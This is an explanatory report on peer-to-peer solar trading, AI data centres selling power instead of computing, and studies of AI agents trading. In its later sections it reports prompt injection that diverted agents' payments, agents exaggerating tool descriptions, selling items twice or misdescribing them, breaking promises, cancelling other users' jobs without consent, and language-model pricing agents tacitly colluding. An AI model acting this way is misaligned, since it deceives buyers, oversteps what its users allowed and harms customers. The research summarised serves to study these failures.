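The households' solar panels met about a third of their demand. But surplus power from one roof flows mostly to the nearest users whether or not a market exists, so an auction affects payments more than where the power goes. An auction saves energy or relieves the grid only if batteries and appliances respond to the price, as the thermostats did on the Olympic Peninsula. Some Quartierstrom households enjoyed setting prices, while others preferred to let the software do it.

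The trial depended on a willing utility and public research funding, and it ended in early 2020. A simpler successor did not use the blockchain. Since January 2026, Swiss law has allowed neighbours in the same municipality to trade over the public grid at a reduced network charge, which removes one of the main obstacles.

Another obstacle is that households have little to gain. Suppose households buy power at 30 cents per kWh and get 10 cents for their surplus. If one sells to a neighbour at 20 cents instead, each gains 10 cents per kWh. A household that sells 2,000 kWh a year this way gains $200, before paying for equipment and billing. Much of the 20-cent difference normally pays for the network, so if the neighbours keep all of it, other customers have to cover that cost.

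*LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that most households lack the skill to trade. In its simulation, a language model turns each household's wishes into code that works out a good strategy, and a learning program trains by imitating that strategy. The trained programs had lower costs and broke the network's voltage limits less often than programs trained by the comparison methods. But the grid operator sets the trading price at a fixed point between the retail price and the price for surplus power, so the programs decide only how much to generate, store and use. They also all receive the same reward, based on the whole group's costs, so the simulation can't show what would happen if each program tried to get the best deal for its own household.

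## When a machine should sell power instead of computing

An AI data centre buys electricity and sells computing time. If power becomes expensive enough, the data centre earns more by stopping its processors and selling the electricity they would have used. It can do this without a generator if it bought power in advance at a fixed price, because it can sell that power at the spot price instead of using it. A data centre that buys at the spot price saves the same amount per megawatt-hour by not buying.

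### The break-even price

The power price at which the two choices earn the same is

break-even price = net revenue per GPU-hour ÷ electricity used per GPU-hour.

Net revenue here means the rent the owner gives up by stopping, minus any non-electricity costs that stopping avoids. The GPU's purchase price doesn't count, because the owner bears it either way.

A machine with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*). That is about 0.9 kWh per GPU-hour, or 1.2 kWh with a generous allowance for cooling and electrical losses. If the GPU earns $2.40 an hour, the break-even electricity price is $2.40 / 1.2 = $2 per kWh, or $2,000 per MWh.

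The price the owner paid for the power doesn't affect whether to sell it or compute with it. Under a contract at $50 per MWh, the 1.2 kWh used in one GPU-hour costs 6 cents. Computing for that hour brings in $2.40, which leaves $2.34. Selling the same electricity at $2,000 per MWh also brings in $2.40 and leaves $2.34.

The break-even power price rises with the rental rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate in mid-October at $3.53 an hour. The break-even price is about $2,280 per MWh at the $2.74 transaction rate and $2,940 at the advertised rate.

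The break-even price also depends on how the data centre cuts its power. A paused GPU still draws some electricity, so if pausing frees only 0.9 kWh, the break-even rises to about $2,670 per MWh. Slowing the GPU can be much cheaper than stopping it. If a 25% power cut reduces output by 10%, the owner loses 24 cents and frees 0.3 kWh, for a break-even of $800 per MWh.

### How often power costs that much

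The table uses prices from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), which covers PJM, the grid in the eastern United States described above.

| | Price per MWh | Electricity for one GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| PJM average, January to June 2026 | $72.54 | 9 cents |
| PJM energy cost, January 2026 | $155.39 | 19 cents |
| Break-even | $2,000 | $2.40 |

The average price would have to rise almost 28-fold before a busy data centre stopped computing, but prices can spike briefly above the average. When a line is overloaded and no power station can relieve it, PJM's software assigns a default value of $2,000 to each extra MWh on that line. In the example of Upton and Downton, every extra MWh used in Downton would cross the overloaded line, so the price there would rise by $2,000. On a real network, using one more MWh might add only 0.3 MWh to the overloaded line, and the price would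 rise by $600.

Such overloads happen near data centres. Monitoring Analytics reports that lines in "Data Center Alley", in northern Virginia, exceeded their limits for several hours on 26 May 2026. Shortages across the PJM system are rarer. PJM (2026) counted 22 five-minute intervals of shortage pricing in January, less than two hours in total, even though the month had a severe winter storm.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, adds a surcharge to the power price when reserves run low. The surcharge applied for only 57 hours in 2025 and averaged $2.26 per MWh in those hours, according to McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*. But during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, Texas prices stayed near their cap of $9,000 per MWh (now $5,000) for about four days, and any AI data centre that still had power would have earned more by selling it than by computing.

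On price alone, a busy AI data centre would probably give up power for only a few hours in an ordinary year, and in some years not at all. If the price reached $3,000 for ten hours, stopping for those hours would gain the owner $12 per GPU, while a year of computing earns about $21,000 per GPU. Many owners might not think $12 worth the trouble.

### Work that can wait

If a job can run later, the owner loses only what the delay costs. The break-even becomes

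later power price + cost of delay per GPU-hour ÷ electricity used per GPU-hour.

A training run due on Friday could pause on Tuesday evening, sell its power, and make up the time overnight, when power costs $40 per MWh. If the delay costs 6 cents per GPU-hour, equivalent to another $50 per MWh, pausing is profitable whenever the evening price is above $90, as it often is.

This works only if the data centre has spare GPU-hours later. In a fully booked cluster, the postponed work displaces another customer's, and the cost of stopping returns to $2.40. Owners of expensive processors try to keep them booked, so the data centres with the most valuable hardware tend to have the least spare capacity for postponed work.

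The savings are also small. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) simulated a fleet of data centres facing California's 2025 prices and found that coordinated scheduling saved 6.3% for the same amount of work. At a power cost of 9 cents per GPU-hour, that is about half a cent. Part of the saving came from running the GPUs more efficiently, which would save money even if the power price never changed.

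Savings could shrink further if many data centres responded to the same prices. If every program moves its work to 3 a.m. because power is cheap then, the added demand will raise the 3 a.m. price. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026), which models 11 sites in Texas, makes this point in its title.

### What bitcoin miners earn by switching off

Bitcoin miners have sold power this way for years because their break-even is far lower. In a March 2025 assessment, ERCOT assumed that miners cut their use to about 5% of the maximum when power costs more than $80.26 per MWh, according to *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025). That price is one twenty-fifth of the AI figure. Mining is also easy to interrupt because no customer is waiting for a result.

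Miners in Texas cut their power use by about 3,151 MW when demand reached its summer peak on 18 August 2025, according to ERCOT's *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review* (2025). ERCOT estimates that the peak would have been 88,530 MW instead of 83,878 MW without cuts by miners and other large users. Miners had an incentive beyond the power price, because Texas also bases large users' transmission charges on how much they draw at the summer peaks.

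Riot Platforms, a mining company with long-term power contracts in Texas, reported that in July 2022 it left 11,717 MWh unused and received $9.5 million in credits, or about $810 per MWh (Fortune, 2022). It mined 318 bitcoin instead of the 402 possible at full power. At that month's average price, the 84 it gave up were worth $1.8 million, or about $155 per unused MWh. The credits were therefore worth roughly five times the lost bitcoin. At the same $810 per MWh, an H100 would have earned more by computing, because selling 1.2 kWh would have brought in only 97 cents.

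August 2023 was even more lucrative. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023) lists $24.2 million for power sold back at spot prices and $7.4 million from demand response programmes, which pay customers to cut their use when the grid needs it. Riot mined 333 bitcoin that month, worth about $9.3 million, so switching off earned it more than three times as much as mining did. These are Riot's own unaudited estimates, from a press release for investors. The cuts did free up power during a heat wave, and Riot presents them as a service to Texans, but it profited because it had bought the power in advance and others needed it badly.

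Miners' willingness to stop depends on the price of bitcoin. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) finds that miners tolerate higher power prices when mining pays better. The same should hold for AI data centres, so a grid operator that counts on them to reduce their power use could get a smaller reduction whenever GPU rents rise.

### Trials with AI data centres

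The start-up Emerald AI sells software that lowers a data centre's power use by slowing or pausing some of its jobs. In May 2025 it tested the software on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) report in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that, on two days of the trial, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours while local demand peaked.

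The software sorted jobs by how much they could slow down over three to six hours: not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. It then capped the power of some GPUs, paused some jobs and gave others fewer GPUs. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit. But many limits were loose, since in three of the four mixes of jobs, at least 26 of the 32 machines ran work that could slow by 25% or more. The team had also measured in advance how each job would respond to less power.

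In a later, harder trial in London, the software controlled 96 newer GPUs in a 130-kilowatt cluster for five days without knowing which jobs would arrive. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, report that it met every power target, more than 200 in all. It cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise request, and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at almost full speed while flexible jobs waited.

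The same team moved 10% of an AI model's live traffic from Virginia to Illinois while Virginia's grid was under strain. This shifts electricity demand instead of reducing it, so it helps when a power line is full but not when power is short overall.

Emerald AI's staff wrote both papers with partners that included Nvidia, which sells more chips if data centres can connect sooner. Utilities or grid companies set the targets, which makes the results more credible, but no independent group has reproduced them. The trials were also tiny. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs needs power equipment for about 131 MW, a thousand times the London cluster. Emerald AI, Nvidia and the data-centre company Digital Realty plan to open a nearly 100 MW site in Virginia late in 2026, which would be a much better test.

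### Flexibility in exchange for a faster connection

At the GPUs' rated power, the three-hour, 25% cut in Phoenix would have saved about 77 kWh, worth less than $6 at PJM's average price. In return for such cuts, data-centre companies want a quicker connection to the grid.

Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the US grid could take up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their power by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. (That is 2.3% of the year, not "far less than 1% of the time", as they describe it.) If output fell in step with power, each GPU would lose the equivalent of 50 hours' work a year, worth $120. A GPU waiting for power loses the same amount in about two days. Newkirk and colleagues put the wait for a connection at more than five years in some regions. The trade looks very good for the data centre even if it shortens that wait by only a few weeks.

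Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance on 16 September 2026 to lobby regulators for faster and larger connections for data centres that commit to cutting their demand. These data centres could pause jobs, use batteries or run their own generators. The Alliance's members include the AI company Anthropic, the utility National Grid and several power producers. According to *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026), it is a relaunch of a demand-response group from 2014 that had become largely inactive.

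Varun Sivaram, Emerald AI's chief executive, told Harder that only cuts that are "verifiable and enforceable" should qualify. This condition is essential because a data centre that already has its connection has little reason to give up $2.40 of work for 9 cents' worth of power. Emerald AI also has a commercial interest in the condition, since it sells the means of meeting it. Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that, as of June, utilities and developers were negotiating such agreements without common guidelines.

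### Paying other people to switch off

Google can also pay others to use less electricity. In October 2026, Google and Voltus, a company that manages customers' electricity use, announced a plan for one gigawatt of such cuts in the PJM grid, ten times their June target. Homes and businesses will reduce their use or supply battery power when demand peaks. St. John (2026), in *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*, reports that Voltus is signing up these customers through 2040.

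In *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM* (Lutz, 2026), Google's head of data center energy says it is often faster and cheaper to pay others to adjust their power use than to adjust Google's own data centres. Stopping H100s to cut demand by one gigawatt for an hour would lose $2 million in rent, so the break-even price is $2,000 per MWh. If shops and offices would turn down their air conditioning for $300 per MWh, the same cut would cost $300,000.

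Voltus says the gigawatt will come on top of what it already offers PJM. Otherwise, Google would be paying for cuts that the grid was going to get anyway. Google has given no timeline and has not said which data centres the plan will support. Google says it can also cut a separate gigawatt from its own demand under agreements with utilities across the country.

### What is automatic

| Arrangement | What software does | What people decide or sign |
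|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Can stop the machines above a set price | Power contracts and the threshold |
| Emerald AI's trials | Chooses which jobs to slow and sets power limits | Size and timing of the cuts, and how far each job may slow |
| Faster connections | Would carry out and measure the cuts | Regulators' rules and each connection agreement |
| Google and Voltus | Controls equipment in homes and businesses | Payments and commitments through 2040 |

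Software in all four works at the first degree of autonomy. Most of the money also depends on promises people make in advance. Demand response in PJM earned $523.6 million in 2025, 88% of it from the emergency programme (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*).

A program that compared GPU rental prices with power prices every five minutes would be simple to write. The main obstacle to switching from computing to selling power is how data centres sell computing time. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) points out that most contracts keep one price all day, so the customer has no reason to pause when power is scarce, and the owner has promised not to interrupt the work. The paper proposes a price for computing that changes with conditions in the data centre and on the grid. An AI agent with a forecast due on Friday could then decide for itself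 whether to pay Tuesday evening's price or wait.

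## What AI agents do when left to trade

A trading program at the first degree of autonomy only has to follow its owner's instructions. At the second degree, an AI agent has to recognise that a trade would help, find someone to trade with and judge the price. Researchers have started testing these abilities in agents built on language models, mostly in simulations and with goods other than electricity or computing time.

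### Whether agents start trading unprompted

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) let AI agents transfer "energy" to one another but never told them to trade. Each simulated world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. Every agent began with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day to stay in the world and 0.08 units for each call to its language model. An agent dropped out when its balance reached zero. The agents could also send messages and vote for a leader.

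Each day the researchers offered three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Only the agent assigned to a puzzle could work on it. A program checked the answers, and correct answers were the only source of new energy.

In a separate world without paid tasks, the agents exchanged 83 messages and elected leaders but made no transfers. With paid tasks, they made 86 transfers across 12 worlds. This is weak evidence that paid work starts the transfers, because there was only one world without tasks, and two of the 12 worlds with tasks had no transfers either. The agents in the world without tasks also had little reason to pay one another, since they had nothing to sell and still had energy left when a limit on model calls ended their run.

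Few of the 86 transfers look like purchases. They averaged 1.6 units, about half of one day's charge. Thirty of them rescued an agent that could not have covered its next daily charge, and the researchers also counted 18 loans with a repayment within a day. The closest thing to a sale was the exchange of a vote for a task, which happened three times. One agent promised another a task for its vote, won the election, gave all three tasks to others and later admitted breaking its promise. The experiment shows that agents will help and lend to one another without instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether they will buy and sell.

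Zhang and Shang also tested what happens when one agent controls the work. In six of the 12 worlds, the elected leader assigned the tasks. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but software assigned the tasks at random. Their inequality index averages the Gini coefficients for tasks received and energy held. A Gini coefficient is zero when everyone has the same amount and approaches one when a single member of a large group has everything.

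The index was 0.085 higher when the leader had real power. Most of the difference was in energy, where the coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for tasks. Agents that had dropped out counted as having no energy, so the index partly measures how unevenly agents ran out of energy. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, but tasks went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days in their worlds.

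The result only just passed the researchers' significance test, with a p-value of 0.025, exactly the limit they had set in advance. They used two families of models, GPT and DeepSeek, with three worlds of each kind per family. Of the 400 ways to relabel those worlds, 10 (2.5%) give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

In four other worlds, agents could still see and transfer their energy, but running out had no consequences. Agents in these worlds made one transfer, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds where energy mattered. Two GPT worlds account for nearly all of this drop, since the DeepSeek agents made almost no transfers even when energy mattered. The agents still competed for tasks, with 36 promises of work and 89 contested elections, even though the energy they earned was useless. Agents may pursue a reward simply because the setting presents it as one.

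The "energy" in these worlds was a number in a ledger, and the agents exchanged no electricity or processors. All income came from the researchers, and transfers only moved existing energy between agents, so no agent could support itself by serving another. Across the 12 worlds, the agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of what daily charges and model calls deducted, so the total stock of energy shrank. The average agent lasted 11 days.

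### Language models in a double auction

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with language models in place of people. The researchers told the agents to trade and measured how well they did it. Eleven buyers each knew the most they could pay for one unit of a good, and 11 sellers each knew the least they could accept. The competitive price was $2, and a perfect set of trades would have gained the group $7.50 per round.

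| Traders | Share of possible gains, worst to best round | Typical distance of prices from $2 in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | Not given | 3.5% |

The agents lost most of these gains by haggling. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, the smallest step allowed. A round had at most 300 turns, or 50 for each of the six trades expected at the competitive price, so one-cent steps could close a gap of only 50 cents per trade. The GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was almost zero, so many rounds ended before they had made worthwhile trades. In its worst round, the group gained $2.70 of the possible $7.50.

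Longer rounds would probably have helped. The researchers also told the agents to maximise profit without saying how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading at all. The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size.

Much simpler programs can do well in this kind of auction. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed that programs bidding at random, but never at a loss, came close to the efficiency of human traders. A firm that buys power or GPU-hours on an exchange may therefore do better if its AI agent sets the quantity and maximum price and an ordinary program places the orders.

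### Choosing among sellers

Buyers of data and services often have to compare sellers that offer different things. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors by exchanging messages with the businesses' agents. An order was worth nothing unless it met every requirement. For example, a customer who pays $18 for a meal worth $40 to them gains $22, but loses the $18 if the restaurant lacks the parking they requested.

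When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made their choices worse. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

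One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though their own figures show only a 4.5-fold advantage when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but if most buyers do it, a seller gains more from a faster server than from better data.

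The researchers also had some businesses cheat by advertising false awards or invented reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors, or hiding instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business.

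Ordinary advertising can also influence an AI buyer. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models, most of them from the GPT-4o generation, to choose between two equivalent products, one of which carried an extra sentence, such as a claim that it was a bestseller. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six sentences that won at least 95% of choices at equal prices were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. For $100 headphones, the strongest would let a seller charge about $21 more.

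Newer models appear to choose better, though the evidence comes from a different kind of market. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among ten real data tools for Amazon and another ten for Instagram. Each question asked for one fact, such as a product's bestseller rank. The researchers had run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed. With the sellers' original descriptions, the agents succeeded on 89% of the Amazon questions. Perfect choices would have succeeded on 98%, and random ones on 28%.

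The researchers then let AI agents rewrite the descriptions, instructing them only to get their tool selected more often. Agents on all five models tested began to claim that their tools returned data they usually didn't. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, apparently Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list, and their success rate fell to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

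Even a more capable buyer could not have chosen much better from those descriptions. The experiment hid prices, sellers' names and past use, and every question started a new session, so buyers couldn't learn which tools had failed. A free sample or a record of past results would have given them some evidence of quality. AI agents can therefore buy data competently, but only if the market gives them information that sellers can't easily fake.

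### A market in real goods

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated with the others in a chat channel. The agents closed deals without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, about $22 each, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

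This is machine-to-machine trade at the second degree. Agents chose what to trade and with whom, and they agreed prices without a fixed bargaining procedure. The employees still owned everything, set the budgets and delivered the goods. One employee told an agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. The money came from the employee's budget, so even this purchase had a human principal.

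The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers trading with colleagues and spending money they had been given, so strangers might be less satisfied. The interviews lasted under ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price of $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference.

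The people with weaker agents mostly did not notice. They rated their deals equally fair, and of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. An owner who doesn't notice a bad deal has no reason to replace the agent, so small losses could continue through thousands of purchases. An exchange with one clearing price for everyone would limit these losses much more than private haggling does.

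Colleagues also have a good reason to hand over what their agents promised. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulated a second-hand market among the agents of 100 strangers, then tested five models in it. Under ordinary instructions, agents running on each of the five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In about 15% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to, the sale went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

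When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33%, and average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, so a dishonest owner would profit from giving such instructions. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, which made it easy to sell the same item twice. A simple stock check could prevent this, but it would not catch sellers who overstate an item's condition.

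### When agents share a limited resource

An agent that gets a good result for its owner can still leave the group worse off. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four settings where users' requests competed for something scarce:

- Researchers shared a nightly budget of tokens for running AI jobs.
- Programmers shared the machines that test software before a release deadline.
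- Urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of people shared a food order or a travel booking.

In each setting, the researchers compared a team of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent serving all the users. The table gives results for teams whose agents could communicate, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
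|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software testing | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The user's agent almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message.

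Of these tests, the token budget is the closest to a shared supply of compute. In one case, four users wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million, so the agents had to decide which jobs mattered most. Larger teams often failed to do this. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it, so a group's total can improve while some members lose work they needed.

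Better organisation closed much of the gap. In the token test, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's work by value. Teams of four and eight users then did better than a single agent serving everyone, but the largest teams still did not. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was also higher than the single agent's. Separate agents can therefore share a resource well, but only if someone designs the rules.

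Similar agents can also fail because they all do the same thing at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents shared a job queue of limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117 jobs. The same study found that competing sellers can match one another's prices to the cent, which benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

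Small differences between agents can reduce crowding. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that could together complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25 for one model, and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another. Giving the whole group the same number was much less effective. A third model made the same choice in every condition. Agents in an open market would have different owners, budgets and tasks, so they would probably crowd together less than copies of one model in a laboratory.

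Neither the token budget nor the job queue had prices. No user owned a share of the tokens, so an agent with a minor job had nothing to sell to an agent with an urgent one. At $0.001 per request, the 2.4 million requests would have cost $2,400, a strong reason to send fewer. Prices might have helped in both cases, but they would not make an agent read its messages before placing an order. Using a single agent for everyone also requires all users to trust it with their plans, which colleagues may accept more readily than competing firms would.

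## Price-raising and manipulation by trading programs

In most countries it is illegal for sellers to agree to keep prices high. Pricing programs can sometimes keep prices high without any agreement, because each one learns how its rivals react. Economists call this tacit collusion. Manipulation is a separate problem, in which a trader deliberately misleads other traders or keeps them out of the market. Most of the evidence on tacit collusion by software comes from simulations, while the best-documented manipulation took place on a real electricity exchange.

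### How two programs can learn not to compete

Suppose two owners rent out identical GPUs, and each GPU-hour costs them $1 to provide. Buyers want a total of 100 GPU-hours every day. They all rent from the cheaper owner, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each owner's program can charge $3.00 or $2.50.

| Prices | First owner's daily profit | Second owner's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $3.00 | $100 | $100 |
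| First charges $2.50, second $3.00 | $150 | $0 |
| Both charge $2.50 | $75 | $75 |

On any single day, the lower price earns more whatever the other program does. Over many days, two learning programs can still settle on $3.00:

1. At first, both programs try prices at random. Each records its profit together with the previous day's prices.
2. A program that cuts its price earns $150 that day. The other sells nothing, and its records soon show that it does better by matching the cut.
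3. Once both charge $2.50, each earns $25 a day less than before. After two such days the program that cut first has lost its extra $50, and after three it is behind.
4. Its records now show that leaving the price at $3.00 earns more in the long run, so it stops cutting.

Fast reactions make this easier. If the second program matches the cut within a minute, the first gets only a minute of extra sales.

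Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known demonstration that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high in 2020. Their programs used Q-learning, which means that each kept a table estimating how much each price would earn in each situation and updated it after every round. Two such programs typically captured 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the following rounds both returned to the high price. This test helped rule out the possibility that prices were high only because the programs had learned badly.

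Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated learning programs that ran batteries in an electricity market. The programs appeared to collude, but the researchers found that this could happen simply because the programs had stopped trying alternatives too early.

Calvano and colleagues' programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market that never changed. 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years if prices were set once a day, but just under three years if they were set every five minutes, as on some power grids. Owners can also train programs in a simulator beforehand.

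The strongest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. They had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

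### Language models need no training period

In a 2024 paper, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced the learning programs with GPT-4. Two copies of the model set prices for competing firms, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Within 300 rounds they had settled on prices above the competitive level. The models' notes included concerns about starting a price war.

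The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, and higher when it included an instruction not to undermine profitability. Both are ordinary things for a business owner to write, so an owner could start tacit collusion without intending to.

In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues put language-model sellers in a double auction. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and some models did so more readily than others. The previous section describes a similar case, in which Anthropic's sellers matched prices to the cent.

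### Ten buyers and ten sellers of solar power

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated a neighbourhood electricity market. Ten households with solar panels sold surplus power to ten households without any, in a double auction held daily for 100 days. Supply equalled demand. Unmatched buyers paid the utility 20 cents per kWh and unmatched sellers got 10 cents from it, so any price in between was better for both. The clearing price was halfway between the marginal bid and the marginal ask, as in the auction example at the start.

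In one version of the market, the language model gpt-5-mini decided every household's bid. Each day its prompt contained the household's role, the two utility prices, the type of auction, and the household's bids and rewards from the last ten rounds. The model had to choose a price that would maximise the household's gains over future rounds and briefly explain its choice.

In a second version, every household used a simple learning rule. It usually repeated the price that had earned the most so far and occasionally tried another at random. In a third version, households bid at random.

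The language models traded well from the first day. The learning rule took about 40 days to reach a similar volume, and random bidders never reached it. With the learning rule, the price settled at about 16.5 cents. With language models, it rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising when the simulation ended.

| Price per kWh | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cents (language models, start) | 6 cents | 4 cents |
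| 15 cents (equal split) | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 16.5 cents (learning rule, end) | 3.5 cents | 6.5 cents |
| 18 cents (language models, end) | 2 cents | 8 cents |

The buyer's and seller's gains always add up to 10 cents per kWh. The rising price moved 4 cents per kWh from buyers to sellers, or $80 a year for a household that buys 2,000 kWh. It did not reduce the total gain, because the volume of trade stayed high. A regulator might still object to this transfer, but it differs from the usual harm of high prices, which also stop worthwhile purchases.

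### Whether the solar sellers colluded

The market in Lotfi and colleagues' study has many equilibria. Suppose all the buyers bid 18 cents and all the sellers ask 18. A seller who asks 19 loses the sale and gets 10 from the utility. A buyer who bids 17 loses the purchase and pays the utility 20. Nobody can do better by changing their own price, and the same is true at any other price between the two utility prices. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the sellers pushed the price well beyond equilibrium because they treat 15 cents as the market's equilibrium, but 15 is only the price that splits the gain from trade equally between buyer and seller.

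Each of the GPU owners above could have doubled its sales by undercutting the other, and only the expected retaliation stopped it. A solar seller asking 18 cents, however, already sells everything it has, so it would gain nothing by cutting its price even if no rival retaliated. The rise to 18 cents could therefore be hard bargaining rather than tacit collusion.

The paper's explanation is that sellers saw buyers keep accepting higher prices, because the buyers' alternative was to pay 20. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the sellers won. The sellers' alternative was to get 10, so buyers could have used the same reasoning to push the price down to 12.

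Under the auction rule, the price is never higher than the marginal buyer's bid, so when the price was 18, this buyer was bidding at least 18. If buyers bid 18 from the first day to be sure of getting power, and sellers started by asking 10, the price would start at 14. It would then climb to 18, as it did, if the sellers raised their asks to 18 and the buyers never lowered their bids. Separate records of the bids and asks would show whether this happened.

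If so, the cause may be specific to gpt-5-mini, the small model that played all 20 households. Any tendency it has to bid cautiously as a buyer would affect all ten buyers. A different model, or a prompt that told buyers to test lower bids, might have given the opposite result.

Lotfi and colleagues ran one mixed market, with a third of the households using each method. The language model and the learning rule did about equally well. They then raised both utility prices by 7 cents, to 17 and 27 cents. The language model adapted immediately, while the learning rule fell behind even random bidding.

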